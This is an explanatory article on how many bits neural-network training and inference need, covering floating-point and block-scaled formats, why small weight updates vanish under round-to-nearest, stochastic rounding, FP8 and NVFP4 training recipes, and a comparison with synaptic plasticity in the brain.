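# Numerical precision for learning and for inference, in artificial networks and in the brain

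## Bits, training steps and synapses

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. Most of the multiplications involve the network's weights, which are stored numbers that roughly correspond to the strengths of connections between nerve cells. During training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures the error, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that should reduce the error, repeating these steps many thousands of times. Inference is running the trained network on an input without changing its weights.

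Numerical precision is how finely a computer can represent a number, and it depends mainly on how many bits (binary digits) the number gets. Fewer bits mean less memory, less data to move and simpler circuits. Trained networks often work with 4 bits per number or fewer. Training usually uses more, at least for some numbers. Even runs that do most of their arithmetic in 8 or 4 bits tend to keep a 16- or 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small changes can add up. The brain raises a similar puzzle, because its synapses (the connections between neurons) appear to have few distinguishable strengths and to change noisily, yet animals learn. Some estimates of the brain's computation count only operations like those a trained network performs when it is in use, so the precision that learning needs matters for those estimates too.

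### Floating-point numbers

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign. The exponent bits give a power of two, and the mantissa bits give a position between that power of two and the next. Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, an industry standard from seven chip and software companies, define the value of a number with sign field S, exponent field E and mantissa field M as

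v = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

where m is the number of mantissa bits and the bias is a constant that makes negative powers possible. When E is 0, the leading 1 drops out and the power of two stays at 1 − bias, which makes room for zero and a few values close to it. The shorthand ExMy means one sign bit, x exponent bits and y mantissa bits.

| Format | Layout | Gap just above 1 | Largest value |
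|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | E8M23 | 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | E5M10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | E8M7 | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8 | E4M3 | 0.125 | 448 |
| FP8 | E5M2 | 0.25 | 57,344 |
| FP4 | E2M1 | 0.5 | 6 |

BF16, which Google devised for neural networks, has the exponent range of FP32 and gives up most of the mantissa.

A floating-point format with m mantissa bits has 2^m evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next. Each of these intervals is twice as long as the one before it, so the gap between values doubles at every power of two. Higham (2020), in *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*, gives 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 as three consecutive BF16 numbers. Adding 100 to 65,536 in BF16 therefore gives 65,536 again under round-to-nearest, which replaces the result with the closest value the format can hold.

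The gap between adjacent floating-point numbers is roughly constant relative to their size. Higham's *What Is Floating-Point Arithmetic?* (2020) explains that round-to-nearest therefore has a bounded relative error. For BF16 the bound is 1/256, or about three decimal digits. This suits multiplication, where relative error matters, but is much less suitable for adding a small number to a large one, which training does often.

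The non-negative values of the 4-bit floating-point format E2M1 are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The gaps are 0.5 up to 2, 1 from 2 to 4, and 2 from 4 to 6. The negative values mirror these, and since zero appears twice, the 16 possible bit patterns give 15 different numbers. Four bits could instead encode evenly spaced integers, say from −7 to 8. Cook (2026), in *4-bit floating point FP4*, attributes the preference for floating point to its greater dynamic range, the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero magnitudes a format covers.

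### A shared scale for a block of numbers

A range from 0.5 to 6 is far too narrow for a real network, where a typical weight might be 0.02. Block scaling deals with this by storing one shared scale factor for each small group of 4-bit elements. Each number's value is its element times the scale.

Suppose a block contains the five weights in the left-hand column below (a standard MX block has 32). Converting them directly to E2M1 would turn all five into 0, because magnitudes below 0.25 round to 0. The standard procedure for choosing a scale takes the largest power of two that does not exceed the biggest magnitude in the block, here 0.125, and divides it by the largest power of two in E2M1, which is 4, giving a scale of 1/32.

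| Weight | Weight ÷ scale | Nearest E2M1 value | Value × scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 5.44 | 6 | 0.1875 |
| 0.11 | 3.52 | 4 | 0.125 |
| −0.05 | −1.6 | −1.5 | −0.0469 |
| 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.0156 |
| 0.005 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The eight levels now run from 0 to 0.1875 instead of 0 to 6. The errors are still large (0.02 has lost more than a fifth of its value), and the smallest weight has been rounded to 0. A single outlier would do more damage. If the first weight were 3 instead of 0.17, the scale would be 0.5 and the other four weights would all round to 0. The largest weight can also be clamped. If it were 0.24, the scale would still be 1/32, and the conversion would reduce the scaled value from 7.68 to 6.

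With smaller blocks, an outlier affects fewer numbers, but the scales take up more storage. By the formula in *MXCode* (2026), 4-bit numbers take 4.25 bits each when every 32 elements share an 8-bit scale, and 4.5 bits when every 16 do. Scales also differ in format. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) contrasts the power-of-two scales of the 32-element standard, which cover an enormous range in coarse steps, with scales that use some bits for fractions and so fit each block more closely.

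### One training step on one layer

Most of the arithmetic in a large network happens in linear layers, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs. The numbers that pass from layer to layer are the activations. Write X for the matrix of incoming activations, with one row per example (for a language model, one row per token, a word or piece of a word), and W for the layer's weights. The forward pass, which inference and training share, computes

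Y = XW

For example, if the two inputs are 2 and 3 and their weights are 0.5 and −1, the output is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2.

Later layers turn this output into an answer, and a loss function L measures how wrong the answer is. The backward pass then works from the loss towards the input, computing gradients, which say how the error would change with each number in the network. What arrives at our layer is the gradient for its output, G = ∂L/∂Y. Say it is 0.1, so that a small rise in the output would raise the error by a tenth as much. The layer needs two products from it:

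∂L/∂X = G Wᵀ  (gradients for the activations)

∂L/∂W = Xᵀ G  (gradients for the weights)

In the example, the activation gradients are 0.05 and −0.1. The preceding layer uses them in its own two products. A network's first layer can skip computing activation gradients because there is no earlier layer to train. The weight gradients are 0.2 and 0.3. The computer sums these over a whole batch of examples before it changes any weight.

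Then comes the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes. Hao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write it in two lines:

s_t = S(s_{t−1}, g_t)

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η s_t

Here g is the weight gradient, θ the weights, η the learning rate (a small constant) and s the optimizer state. In plain gradient descent, s is the current gradient. Most large models use an optimizer like Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares. The second line is the weight update. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the two weights in the example move from 0.5 and −1 to 0.498 and −1.003.

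Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations such as additions and multiplications; FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and needed about 10^19 to train. In a linear layer, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward product takes 2 FLOP per weight per token. Training adds two backward products of the same size, bringing the total to 6, as the chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* in the online book *How To Scale Your Model* derives. The weights are updated only once per batch. Hobbhahn and Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing for AI, estimate that the update takes 2 FLOP per weight for plain gradient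 descent and roughly 18 for Adam. With a batch of a million tokens, Adam's update therefore takes roughly 18 FLOP per weight, compared with 6 million for the forward and backward products. Doing the update in 32 bits thus accounts for very little of the arithmetic, but it requires more memory because every weight needs a 32-bit copy.

A FLOP count also leaves out precision. A 4-bit multiplication and a 32-bit one each count as one FLOP, though the 32-bit one uses much more hardware resources. For example, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) lists the GB200 chip as four times faster in FP4 than in BF16.

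### Where precision can be cut

Wang, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Neural Networks with 8-bit Floating Point Numbers*, trained an image classifier at IBM while lowering the precision of one part of the process at a time. They tried 8-bit inputs to the matrix products, then 16-bit sums inside the products, then 16-bit weight updates. Every one of these cuts, made alone and without further precautions, hurt training relative to a 32-bit baseline. If one also separates the inputs of the forward product from those of the backward products, there are four places to save bits:

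1. forward operands, the activations and weights that enter the forward product;
2. backward operands, meaning the gradients that arrive from later layers and the weights and activations they multiply;
3. sums inside a product, the running totals to which the hardware adds one term after another;
4. the stored weight that receives the update.

In principle, operands tolerate low precision best, because each is one of hundreds or thousands of terms in a sum, and rounding errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Running totals tolerate it less well, because small additions to a large total can be rounded away. Wang and colleagues added up random numbers with a mean of 1 in a 16-bit format with 9 mantissa bits, and the total stopped growing after about 4,096 terms. At 4,096, adjacent values in that format are 8 apart, so round-to-nearest discards any addition smaller than 4, and all of their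 numbers were below 4. They fixed this by adding the numbers in chunks of 64 and then adding the subtotals. NVIDIA's current chips avoid the problem by multiplying in 4 bits and summing at higher precision.

The stored weight has the same rounding problem, but over training steps rather than over the terms of one sum. The second weight in the example above should become −1.003. The nearest BF16 values are −1 and −1.0078, so round-to-nearest returns the weight to −1 and the update is lost. The common remedy is to accumulate updates in a high-precision copy of the weights, called master weights. In *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023) convert the inputs of all three products to a narrow format at each step and apply the update to an FP32 copy of the weights. Another remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the result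 is correct on average.

### Synapses

A neuron sends brief electrical impulses (spikes) along a fibre that ends at synapses, its contact points with other cells. A spike arriving at a synapse can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and open channels in the receiving cell, which changes that cell's voltage. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the receiving cell also fires a spike. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse". Modellers often summarise the expected size of the spike's effect as a single number, the synaptic weight or strength. Synaptic plasticity is lasting change in that strength.

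Its best-studied form is long-term potentiation. In the standard experiment, described in *Synaptic memory and CaMKII* (Nicoll and Schulman, 2023), a researcher stimulates fibres in a slice of brain tissue once every ten seconds, gives 100 pulses within one second, then returns to the slow rate. The responses stay larger than before. This change requires input at the synapse and a strong voltage shift in the receiving cell at the same time, and inactive neighbouring synapses do not strengthen. Calcium flowing into the receiving cell triggers potentiation, and the synapse ends up with more AMPA receptors, the molecules that carry most of the ordinary signal. Long-term depression is the reverse. Low-frequency stimulation can cause it, and the synapse loses AMPA receptors, according to *GluN2B-NMDAR subunit contribution on synaptic plasticity*. Potentiation can last for weeks or months in living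 rodents, though *Contributions of site- and sex-specific LTPs to everyday memory* cautions that most experiments do not establish whether the effect they study lasts at all.

### What evidence from inference leaves open

The evidence that trained networks can run on few bits is good but uneven. Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues converted GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, to narrow formats without retraining it. With 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations, it predicted the last word of a passage correctly 75.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in FP32. On a small set of questions about international law, the same conversion lowered its accuracy by about 16 percentage points. Reducing the activations to 4 bits as well lowered its word-prediction accuracy to 62.3%.

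Their result for ResNet-50, an image classifier, is more telling. Direct conversion to 4 bits cut its accuracy from 77.4% to 42.4%, and brief further training with a 4-bit forward pass brought it back to 74.9%. The backward pass during this training ran in FP32, so the network that works well at 4 bits for inference learned to do so using numbers eight times as wide.

Inference uses only the forward operands and the sums in the forward product. Training also uses backward operands and a stored weight that must absorb changes of 0.003, so a network's performance when running on 4 bits doesn't show how many bits it needs to learn. Learning may require high-precision storage somewhere, or low-precision storage may be enough with the right kind of rounding. Similarly, counting a synapse's distinguishable strengths measures the precision of the weight applied to a passing spike. It doesn't show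 whether small changes accumulate elsewhere in the synapse before they affect its strength, or whether the brain learns without any such store.

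## Why small weight changes vanish and how stochastic rounding keeps them

Between 1/64 and 1/32, BF16 has 128 evenly spaced values, so neighbouring values are 1/8,192 apart, or about 0.000122. A weight of 0.02 is stored as the closest of these, 0.0200195, and the next value up is 0.0201416. If an update adds 0.00001, the exact sum is 0.0200295, which round-to-nearest turns back into 0.0200195. The next training step starts from the same weight, so another update of that size is lost too. A thousand of these updates should raise the weight by 0.01, half its original value, but they leave it unchanged.

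Each error is harmless on its own. Converting a weight of this size to BF16 for inference can introduce an error of up to 0.000061, six times as large as the lost update, with little effect on the network. But conversion errors have random signs and partly cancel, whereas the errors here all have the same sign, so their sum, called rounding bias, grows with every step.

Half the gap between neighboring BF16 values is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight, depending on where the weight falls between two powers of two. Singh (2026) points out in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* that every update below 1/512 of a weight therefore disappears, as do some up to 1/256. Adam makes such updates common because it divides the average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a weight's step is rarely much larger than the learning rate, however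 steep the gradient. Fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model on a new task, often uses learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001. A step of 0.00001 can't change any weight larger than about 0.004.

Singh measured how much losing these updates harms models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Singh fine-tuned one of them, the 4.1-billion-weight π0.5, on simulated object-handling tasks, once with 87% of the weights in BF16 and no higher-precision copy, as the software's guide recommends, and once with all of them in FP32. At the default learning rate, the robot succeeded in 89.0% of attempts with BF16 weights and 97.7% with FP32. At a tenth of that rate, it succeeded in 5.1% and 80.9%. The second gap probably overstates the problem, because the runs were short and even the FP32 model had not finished learning. In both cases, the training loss fell whether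 or not rounding erased the updates, so it would have given a developer little warning.

Even at the default rate, rounding erased at least 96.7% of the updates to the BF16 weights at every step Singh checked, and the model still reached 89%. The model can still learn because some updates survive, either because they are large or because the weight is small and the gaps between representable values near it are narrow. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports a similar result for a small language model trained without an FP32 copy of its weights. After 40 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005, 93% of the weights had not changed by a single bit, yet the weights as a whole had moved half as far as they did with an FP32 copy.

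### Accumulating in a finer copy

Researchers knew early on that the update needs more bits than the passes. Courbariaux, David and Bengio (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks with Low Precision Multiplications*, argued this from the form of the final weight. Under plain gradient descent it is the starting value minus a long sum:

θ_T = θ_0 − η (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T)

Each gradient comes from a different random batch of examples, and much of the variation between batches averages out as the updates add up. The passes that compute each gradient can therefore use low precision. But each update is small compared with the weight, so the stored weight needs enough bits for the update to change it.

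Their experiments gave this argument only modest support. They trained image classifiers in a format with evenly spaced values, in which each group of numbers shared an adjustable scale, much like block scaling with larger groups. With everything else kept at 32 bits, the error rose sharply when the passes had fewer than 10 bits or the weight updates fewer than 12, a difference of just two bits. With a single fixed scale for the whole network, both limits were 20 bits. Running the passes at 10 bits and the updates at 12 raised the error from 14.1% to 14.8% on small colour photographs, and from 2.7% to almost 5% on photographs of house numbers.

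Three years later, *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017), from Baidu and NVIDIA, turned the idea into the method that most training still follows. The team kept master weights in FP32 and ran the forward and backward passes on a copy rounded to FP16. They gave two reasons why updates vanish without the FP32 weights. Some updates are too small for FP16 to represent. In a Mandarin speech recogniser, about 5% of the weight gradients were below the format's smallest positive value even before multiplication by the learning rate. Other updates fit into FP16 but are too small relative to the weight to change it, which can happen once the weight is 2,048 times as large as the update. BF16, with its wider range and coarser steps, largely avoids the first problem but makes the second worse.

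The speech recogniser matched its FP32 baseline when the updates were added to an FP32 copy of the weights, but lost 80% of its accuracy when they were added directly to FP16 weights. Narang and colleagues wrote that not every network needs the copy. The extra memory it takes seemed acceptable, since activations took up most of the memory in their training runs.

For the weight of 0.02, FP32 values are about 0.000000002 apart, so the master copy records an update of 0.00001 almost exactly. The BF16 copy used in the forward and backward passes stays at 0.0200195 for six updates. The seventh takes the master weight past the midpoint between 0.0200195 and the next BF16 value, 0.0201416, so the BF16 copy changes to 0.0201416. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, call an update "absorbed" when it leaves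 the BF16 copy unchanged. The master copy keeps absorbed updates, and they change the BF16 copy once enough of them accumulate.

A delay in updating the weights can itself do harm in reinforcement learning, where a language model learns from the scores given to its answers. The BF16 copy of the model writes those answers. According to *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026), only 0.4–0.5% of its weights change at each step, and round-to-nearest holds the same weights back in the same direction for 50 to 150 steps. The answers therefore come from an outdated version of the model in training. In *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026), 9.21% of the FP16 weights had changed after the first round of training but only 1.16% of the BF16 weights, and the BF16 model learned more slowly at first. Rounding its weights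 stochastically closed the gap in speed. A higher learning rate did too, but the model then drifted further from its starting point.

### Rounding up or down by chance

Stochastic rounding removes the threshold below which an update has no effect. Let a and b be the format's values just below and just above a number x, and let Δ = b − a be the gap between them. The rule is

round x up to b with probability p = (x − a)/Δ

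round x down to a with probability 1 − p = (b − x)/Δ

If the format held only whole numbers, 0.3 would become 1 three times out of ten and 0 otherwise.

The average result is exactly x, so the rule is unbiased:

E[Q(x)] = p b + (1 − p) a = a + pΔ = a + (x − a) = x

Its variance follows in a few lines. The error is b − x with probability p, and a − x with probability 1 − p, so the mean squared error is

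p (b − x)² + (1 − p)(x − a)²

= [(x − a)(b − x)² + (b − x)(x − a)²] / Δ

= (x − a)(b − x) [(b − x) + (x − a)] / Δ

= (x − a)(b − x)

The last step works because the two distances in square brackets add up to Δ. The variance is zero when the format can hold x exactly, and reaches its maximum of Δ²/4 when x is halfway between two adjacent values the format can hold. With m mantissa bits, the gap Δ is at most |x|/2^m. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (Wang and Mahoney, 2026) uses this to bound the variance by x²/(4 × 4^m), so removing one mantissa bit quadruples the bound.

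A computer can round stochastically without working out the probabilities. It can add a random amount, from zero up to the gap between neighboring representable numbers, to the high-precision result and then cut off the surplus bits.

For the weight of 0.02, each update of 0.00001 now has a chance of 0.00001/0.000122, or about 0.08, of moving the weight up by a full gap. Over 1,000 updates that gives about 82 jumps, with an expected total of 0.01, exactly what the updates should add up to. Each update has a variance of 0.00001 × 0.000112. The random draws are independent, so their variances add, and the standard deviation after 1,000 updates is about 0.001. Most runs therefore end between 0.029 and 0.031. (In some runs the weight passes 1/32, where the gap doubles. The chance of a jump halves there, so the average stays right.)

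In exchange, every single step is less accurate. When round-to-nearest discards an update of 0.00001, the squared error is 0.00001². The mean squared error of stochastic rounding is 11 times as large, and it can never be smaller than that of round-to-nearest. The advantage appears only over many steps. After n equal updates of size d, all too small to survive round-to-nearest, the squared errors are

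round-to-nearest: n² d²

stochastic rounding: n d (Δ − d)

Stochastic rounding is more accurate on average than leaving the weight unchanged once n exceeds Δ/d − 1, which in the example happens at the twelfth update. If the gradient changes sign before then, leaving the weight unchanged would have been more accurate on average.

Random numbers also take time to generate. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness*, describe the problem on Google's TPU v5p chip, which can multiply 8-bit integers twice as fast as BF16 numbers. Drawing a separate random number for every gradient element took so long that one type of network block, in smaller models, ran at 0.58 times its BF16 speed. They instead used one random number for all the gradient elements of a token, then subtracted the common error this creates.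 Full training steps were then 1.24 to 1.32 times as fast as in BF16, with no loss of quality. Rounding the weights takes much less work than rounding the gradients, since it happens only once per batch.

### When the steps get smaller

The learning rate usually falls during training. The table shows the same weight after 1,000 updates in the same direction, for each of three update sizes.

| Update | Chance of a jump | Expected total | Standard deviation |
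|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 8.2% | 0.01 | 0.0011 |
| 0.000001 | 0.82% | 0.001 | 0.00035 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.082% | 0.0001 | 0.00011 |

In the last row the noise is larger than the expected change, and about 44% of such weights would not have moved at all. More steps make up for the lost distance but don't reduce the noise. Covering a distance D in steps of size d takes D/d updates, with a total variance of D(Δ − d), which approaches DΔ instead of zero as d shrinks.

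The consequence is a noise floor. Suppose a weight is close to its best value, the loss curves upwards there with strength h, and gradients from random batches scatter with variance σ². Eventually the weight hovers around the best value with a variance of about

exact arithmetic: η σ² / (2h)

stochastic rounding: Δ E|g| / (2h)

where E|g| is the average size of a batch's gradient, and the second line holds when the steps are much smaller than the gap. In exact arithmetic, a lower learning rate η makes the weight settle. With stochastic rounding η drops out. A lower rate makes the jumps rarer but leaves them as large as before, and just as likely to go the wrong way. Master weights avoid this because many small updates accumulate, and mostly cancel where they disagree, before the low-precision copy moves.

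*Training Quantized Nets* (Li, De and colleagues, 2017) proved that training on a grid has an accuracy limit that depends on how coarse the grid is. It also proved that training with stochastic rounding, unlike ordinary training with random batches, lacks the late "greedy local search" phase in which a model settles into a good solution.

Ozkara, Yu and Park express the same effect as a penalty. In *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025) they show that gradient descent with stochastic rounding behaves as if it were minimising the loss plus an extra term. For a single weight, that term is η/4 times the rounding variance, expressed in units of the gradient. The variance is η|g|(Δ − η|g|). Dividing by η² to change the units, and multiplying by η/4, gives

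|g| (Δ − η|g|) / 4

which tends to Δ|g|/4 as the learning rate goes to zero. The penalty favours solutions where the gradient is small, which may even help, but on a coarse grid it can dominate the loss and stall training.

Ozkara and colleagues also give a toy example in which a weight has to get from 0 to 1 and the format can't hold anything in between. The first two updates are 1/2 each, and all later ones are tiny. With exact arithmetic, the weight reaches 1 in two steps. With stochastic rounding, it does so in three runs out of four. In the fourth, the weight is still at 0, and the smaller the later updates are, the less likely each one is to round it up to 1. They conclude that stochastic rounding needs a higher learning rate than training with FP32 weights.

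Averaging the weights over many steps can remove some of the noise, but the average needs a finer format than the weights. Wang and Mahoney studied averaging in a simplified linear network with exact stored weights, where only the activations were stochastically rounded. In that network, the averaged model's error can fall towards zero as the network and the training run grow together, even if the precision of the activations never improves. Their theory doesn't cover the error floor caused by rounding the weights.

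### What happened in training runs

In 1992, before deep learning, Höhfeld and Fahlman used stochastic rounding for weight updates and trained small networks with fewer than 8 bits. Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues at IBM applied the method to larger networks in *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* (2015). They kept every quantity in the training step in 16-bit fixed point, a format with evenly spaced values, and varied how many of the 16 bits encoded the fraction. With 8 fractional bits, adjacent values are 1/256 apart, so round-to-nearest discards every weight update smaller than 1/512.

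On handwritten digits, a simple network trained well with either rounding rule at 14 fractional bits. With fewer bits, round-to-nearest began to fail, mainly because it rounded most updates to zero, while stochastic rounding worked down to 8 bits. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, didn't converge with round-to-nearest. With stochastic rounding it reached an error of 0.83% at 14 bits and 0.90% at 12, compared with 0.77% in 32-bit floating point. These experiments also rounded the activations and gradients, so they don't measure the effect of lost updates alone.

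On a harder task, classifying small colour photographs, stochastic rounding with 14 fractional bits gave an error of 25.4%, close to the 24.6% of the 32-bit baseline. With 12 bits, the error fell more slowly as training went on and levelled off at 28.8%. Gupta and colleagues attributed this to smaller gradients combined with a falling learning rate, which made updates too sparse even with stochastic rounding. When they added 4 bits after 100 passes through the data, the error came close to the baseline within another 15 to 20 passes.

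*Direct Quantized Training of Language Models with Stochastic Rounding* (2024) tests an extreme case, a language model with 130 million weights that can each take only three values. The model learned with stochastic rounding but failed to converge with deterministic rounding.

Ozkara and colleagues cite two earlier studies of large language models in BF16 in which stochastic rounding did worse than master weights. In one, the loss of a 420-million-weight model was 2% higher. Both studies used the same learning rate for the two methods. Ozkara and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and trained models of up to 6.7 billion weights on 20 to 49 billion tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

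| Weights in the model | BF16, round-to-nearest | BF16, stochastic rounding | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 16.38 | 14.07 | 14.45 |
| 770 million | 15.28 | 12.63 | 12.83 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.81 | 10.46 | 10.48 |
| 2.7 billion | 11.67 | 10.22 | 10.31 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.64 | 10.05 | 10.11 |

The gap between the two rounding rules is 11% to 17%. Stochastic rounding's advantage over FP32 weights is at most 2.6% and may come from the learning rate. The best rate for stochastic rounding was up to 3.5 times the best rate for FP32 weights, and at three of the five sizes the FP32 version diverged at the higher rate. Ozkara and colleagues suspect that rounding noise makes successive gradients less alike, which would keep Adam stable at larger steps. Large runs keep copies of the model on many chips, and the copies drift apart if the chips round independently, so they also had to give every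 copy the same random draws.

Their convergence analysis also favours stochastic rounding. It covers a version of Adam without momentum (the running average of gradients) and bounds the average squared gradient over a run, a standard measure of how close training gets to a point where the loss is flat. Stochastic rounding adds a term proportional to Δ to the bound. Round-to-nearest doubles that term and adds another that scales as Δ/η, so it grows as the learning rate η falls. Both results are upper limits, so round-to-nearest can still do better in a particular run.

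Small batches ought to make lost updates a bigger problem, because they divide the same data into more updates, and usually smaller ones. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) tested this on a 30-million-weight model with FP32 weights, BF16 weights under round-to-nearest, and BF16 weights under stochastic rounding, keeping the optimizer state in FP32 each time. Stochastic rounding brought BF16 close to FP32, even with the smallest batches. They used the same optimizer settings for all three versions, so their result doesn't depend on a learning rate chosen to suit stochastic rounding, unlike the one from Ozkara and colleagues. The model was tiny, but they also fine-tuned one with 4 billion weights on mathematics problems and found no significant difference between FP32 weights and stochastically rounded BF16 weights.

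*Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy* (Shang, 2026) describes a case where, unlike the earlier cases, fewer lost updates did not go with better training. Shang took Pythia-410M, a language model near the end of its training, rounded its weights to an 8-bit grid, and continued training for 256 updates under three rules: FP32 weights, round-to-nearest after each update, or stochastic rounding after each update. A short pilot run in higher precision predicted the share of lost updates very accurately. With Adam's running averages carried over, about 99.7% of the weights did not change at each step under round-to-nearest.

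Yet round-to-nearest gave the best model in all six comparisons. The loss started at 2.434 and fell to about 2.421 with round-to-nearest and to 2.427 with FP32 weights, but rose to 2.447 or higher with stochastic rounding. The order was the same after 512 updates and with a second set of random draws.

Stochastic rounding probably did poorly because the gaps were so large. Near 0.02, neighbouring values on Shang's grid are about 0.00195 apart, 16 times the gap in BF16. By the formula above, updates of 0.00001 would have to keep pointing in the same direction for 195 steps before stochastic rounding beat leaving the weight alone, and few weights in a nearly finished model are likely to drift that steadily. It is less clear why round-to-nearest also beat FP32 weights. Freezing nearly all the weights at each step may have acted like a cut in the learning rate, which often lowers the loss of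 a nearly finished model for a while.

When Shang trained smaller models from scratch for 10,000 updates, also on 8-bit grids, stochastic rounding beat round-to-nearest, as it usually does. It closed 89% to 92% of the loss gap between round-to-nearest and FP32 weights. The number of lost updates is therefore a poor guide to which rule to use. Shang suggests testing the rules more directly, by running each one briefly and comparing the losses. In the Pythia runs, round-to-nearest already had the lower loss at the first check, after 64 updates.

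## What runs in 8 and 4 bits in large training runs, and what stays in 32

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, so developers who want cheaper training cut bits there first. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* lists the peak speeds of matrix products on two recent NVIDIA chips, relative to BF16:

| Inputs to the product | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1× | 1× |
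| 8 or 6 bits | 2× | 2× |
| 4 bits | 4× | 6× |

NVIDIA estimates that training a leading model takes tens to hundreds of yottaFLOP (10^24 FLOP each), so even part of these gains would save a lot of money.

### DeepSeek-V3 in 8 bits

The Chinese company DeepSeek did most of the matrix products for its language model DeepSeek-V3 in FP8. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no open-source large model had used FP8 for training before. All three products of a linear layer take FP8 inputs. Earlier FP8 work had used E4M3 in the forward pass and E5M2, which has more range but one fewer mantissa bit, in the backward pass. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that DeepSeek could use E4M3 everywhere because each small group of numbers had its own scale. A group was either 128 activations of one token or a 128 × 128 square of weights. Training became unstable when DeepSeek scaled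 the activations in squares too.

When adding up FP8 products in matrix multiplications, NVIDIA's H800 chips kept only about 14 bits, which caused relative errors of up to almost 2% in a test with random matrices and 4,096 terms per sum. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to FP32 after every 128 terms, much as Wang and colleagues at IBM had added their numbers in chunks. It also asked chip makers for more precise sums. Tests in *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* suggest that NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, which include the GB200, form an FP32 subtotal from every 64 products.

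DeepSeek used BF16 or FP32 for the parts that take little compute or are sensitive to low precision. These include the table that turns tokens into numbers, the output layer, the normalisation steps and the attention calculation, in which the model relates tokens to one another. It kept the master weights and the accumulated gradients in FP32.

Adam's running averages were the exception. DeepSeek stored them in BF16 and saw no loss of quality. BF16 easily loses small changes, and a training step often changes a weight by less than a thousandth of its value. But in large runs each step typically replaces 5% to 10% of a running average, which BF16 can usually record.

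DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on two smaller models, of 16 billion and 230 billion weights, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers within the usual variation between runs.

### The NVFP4 format

Four bits leave far less room for error. NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, stores E2M1 numbers in blocks of 16, with an E4M3 scale for each block. These scales are finer than the MX standard's powers of two but cover a narrower range, so NVFP4 adds one FP32 factor for the whole matrix:

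matrix factor = 6 × 448 / (largest magnitude in the matrix)

block scale = (largest magnitude in the block / 6) × matrix factor, rounded to E4M3

Here 6 and 448 are the largest E2M1 and E4M3 values. If the five weights from the earlier example form one block, and the largest weight in the matrix is 3, in another block, then the matrix factor is 896. The block scale is 25.4, which E4M3 rounds to 26, so each unit of E2M1 represents 26/896, or 0.0290.

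| Weight | With a power-of-two scale | In NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.1875 | 0.1741 |
| 0.11 | 0.125 | 0.1161 |
| −0.05 | −0.0469 | −0.0435 |
| 0.02 | 0.0156 | 0.0145 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0 |

The two largest weights end up much closer to their true values, and two of the smaller ones slightly further away. The total squared error falls to about a quarter of what it was.

NVIDIA compared the two kinds of scale by training an 8-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens. The final loss was about 2.5% higher than BF16's with MXFP4, the 4-bit format of the MX standard, and 1.5% higher with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to close that one-point gap with NVFP4.

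### Keeping 4-bit training stable

When NVIDIA ran every linear layer in NVFP4 with ordinary rounding, training diverged early, meaning the loss rose instead of falling. Its recipe adds four measures to prevent this.

**Square blocks for weights.** The chip requires each block to run along the dimension that the matrix product sums over. That is down the columns of W for XW and along the rows for GWᵀ, so each weight belongs to two different blocks. A weight of 0.02 may become 0.0145 in a block that also contains 0.17, but 0.0201 in a block whose largest weight is 0.03. The backward pass then computes gradients for a slightly different network from the one that produced the error. NVIDIA avoids this by using a single scale for each 16 × 16 square of weights. An outlier then affects 255 other weights instead of 15, but the loss still improved in tests on a 1.2-billion-weight model.

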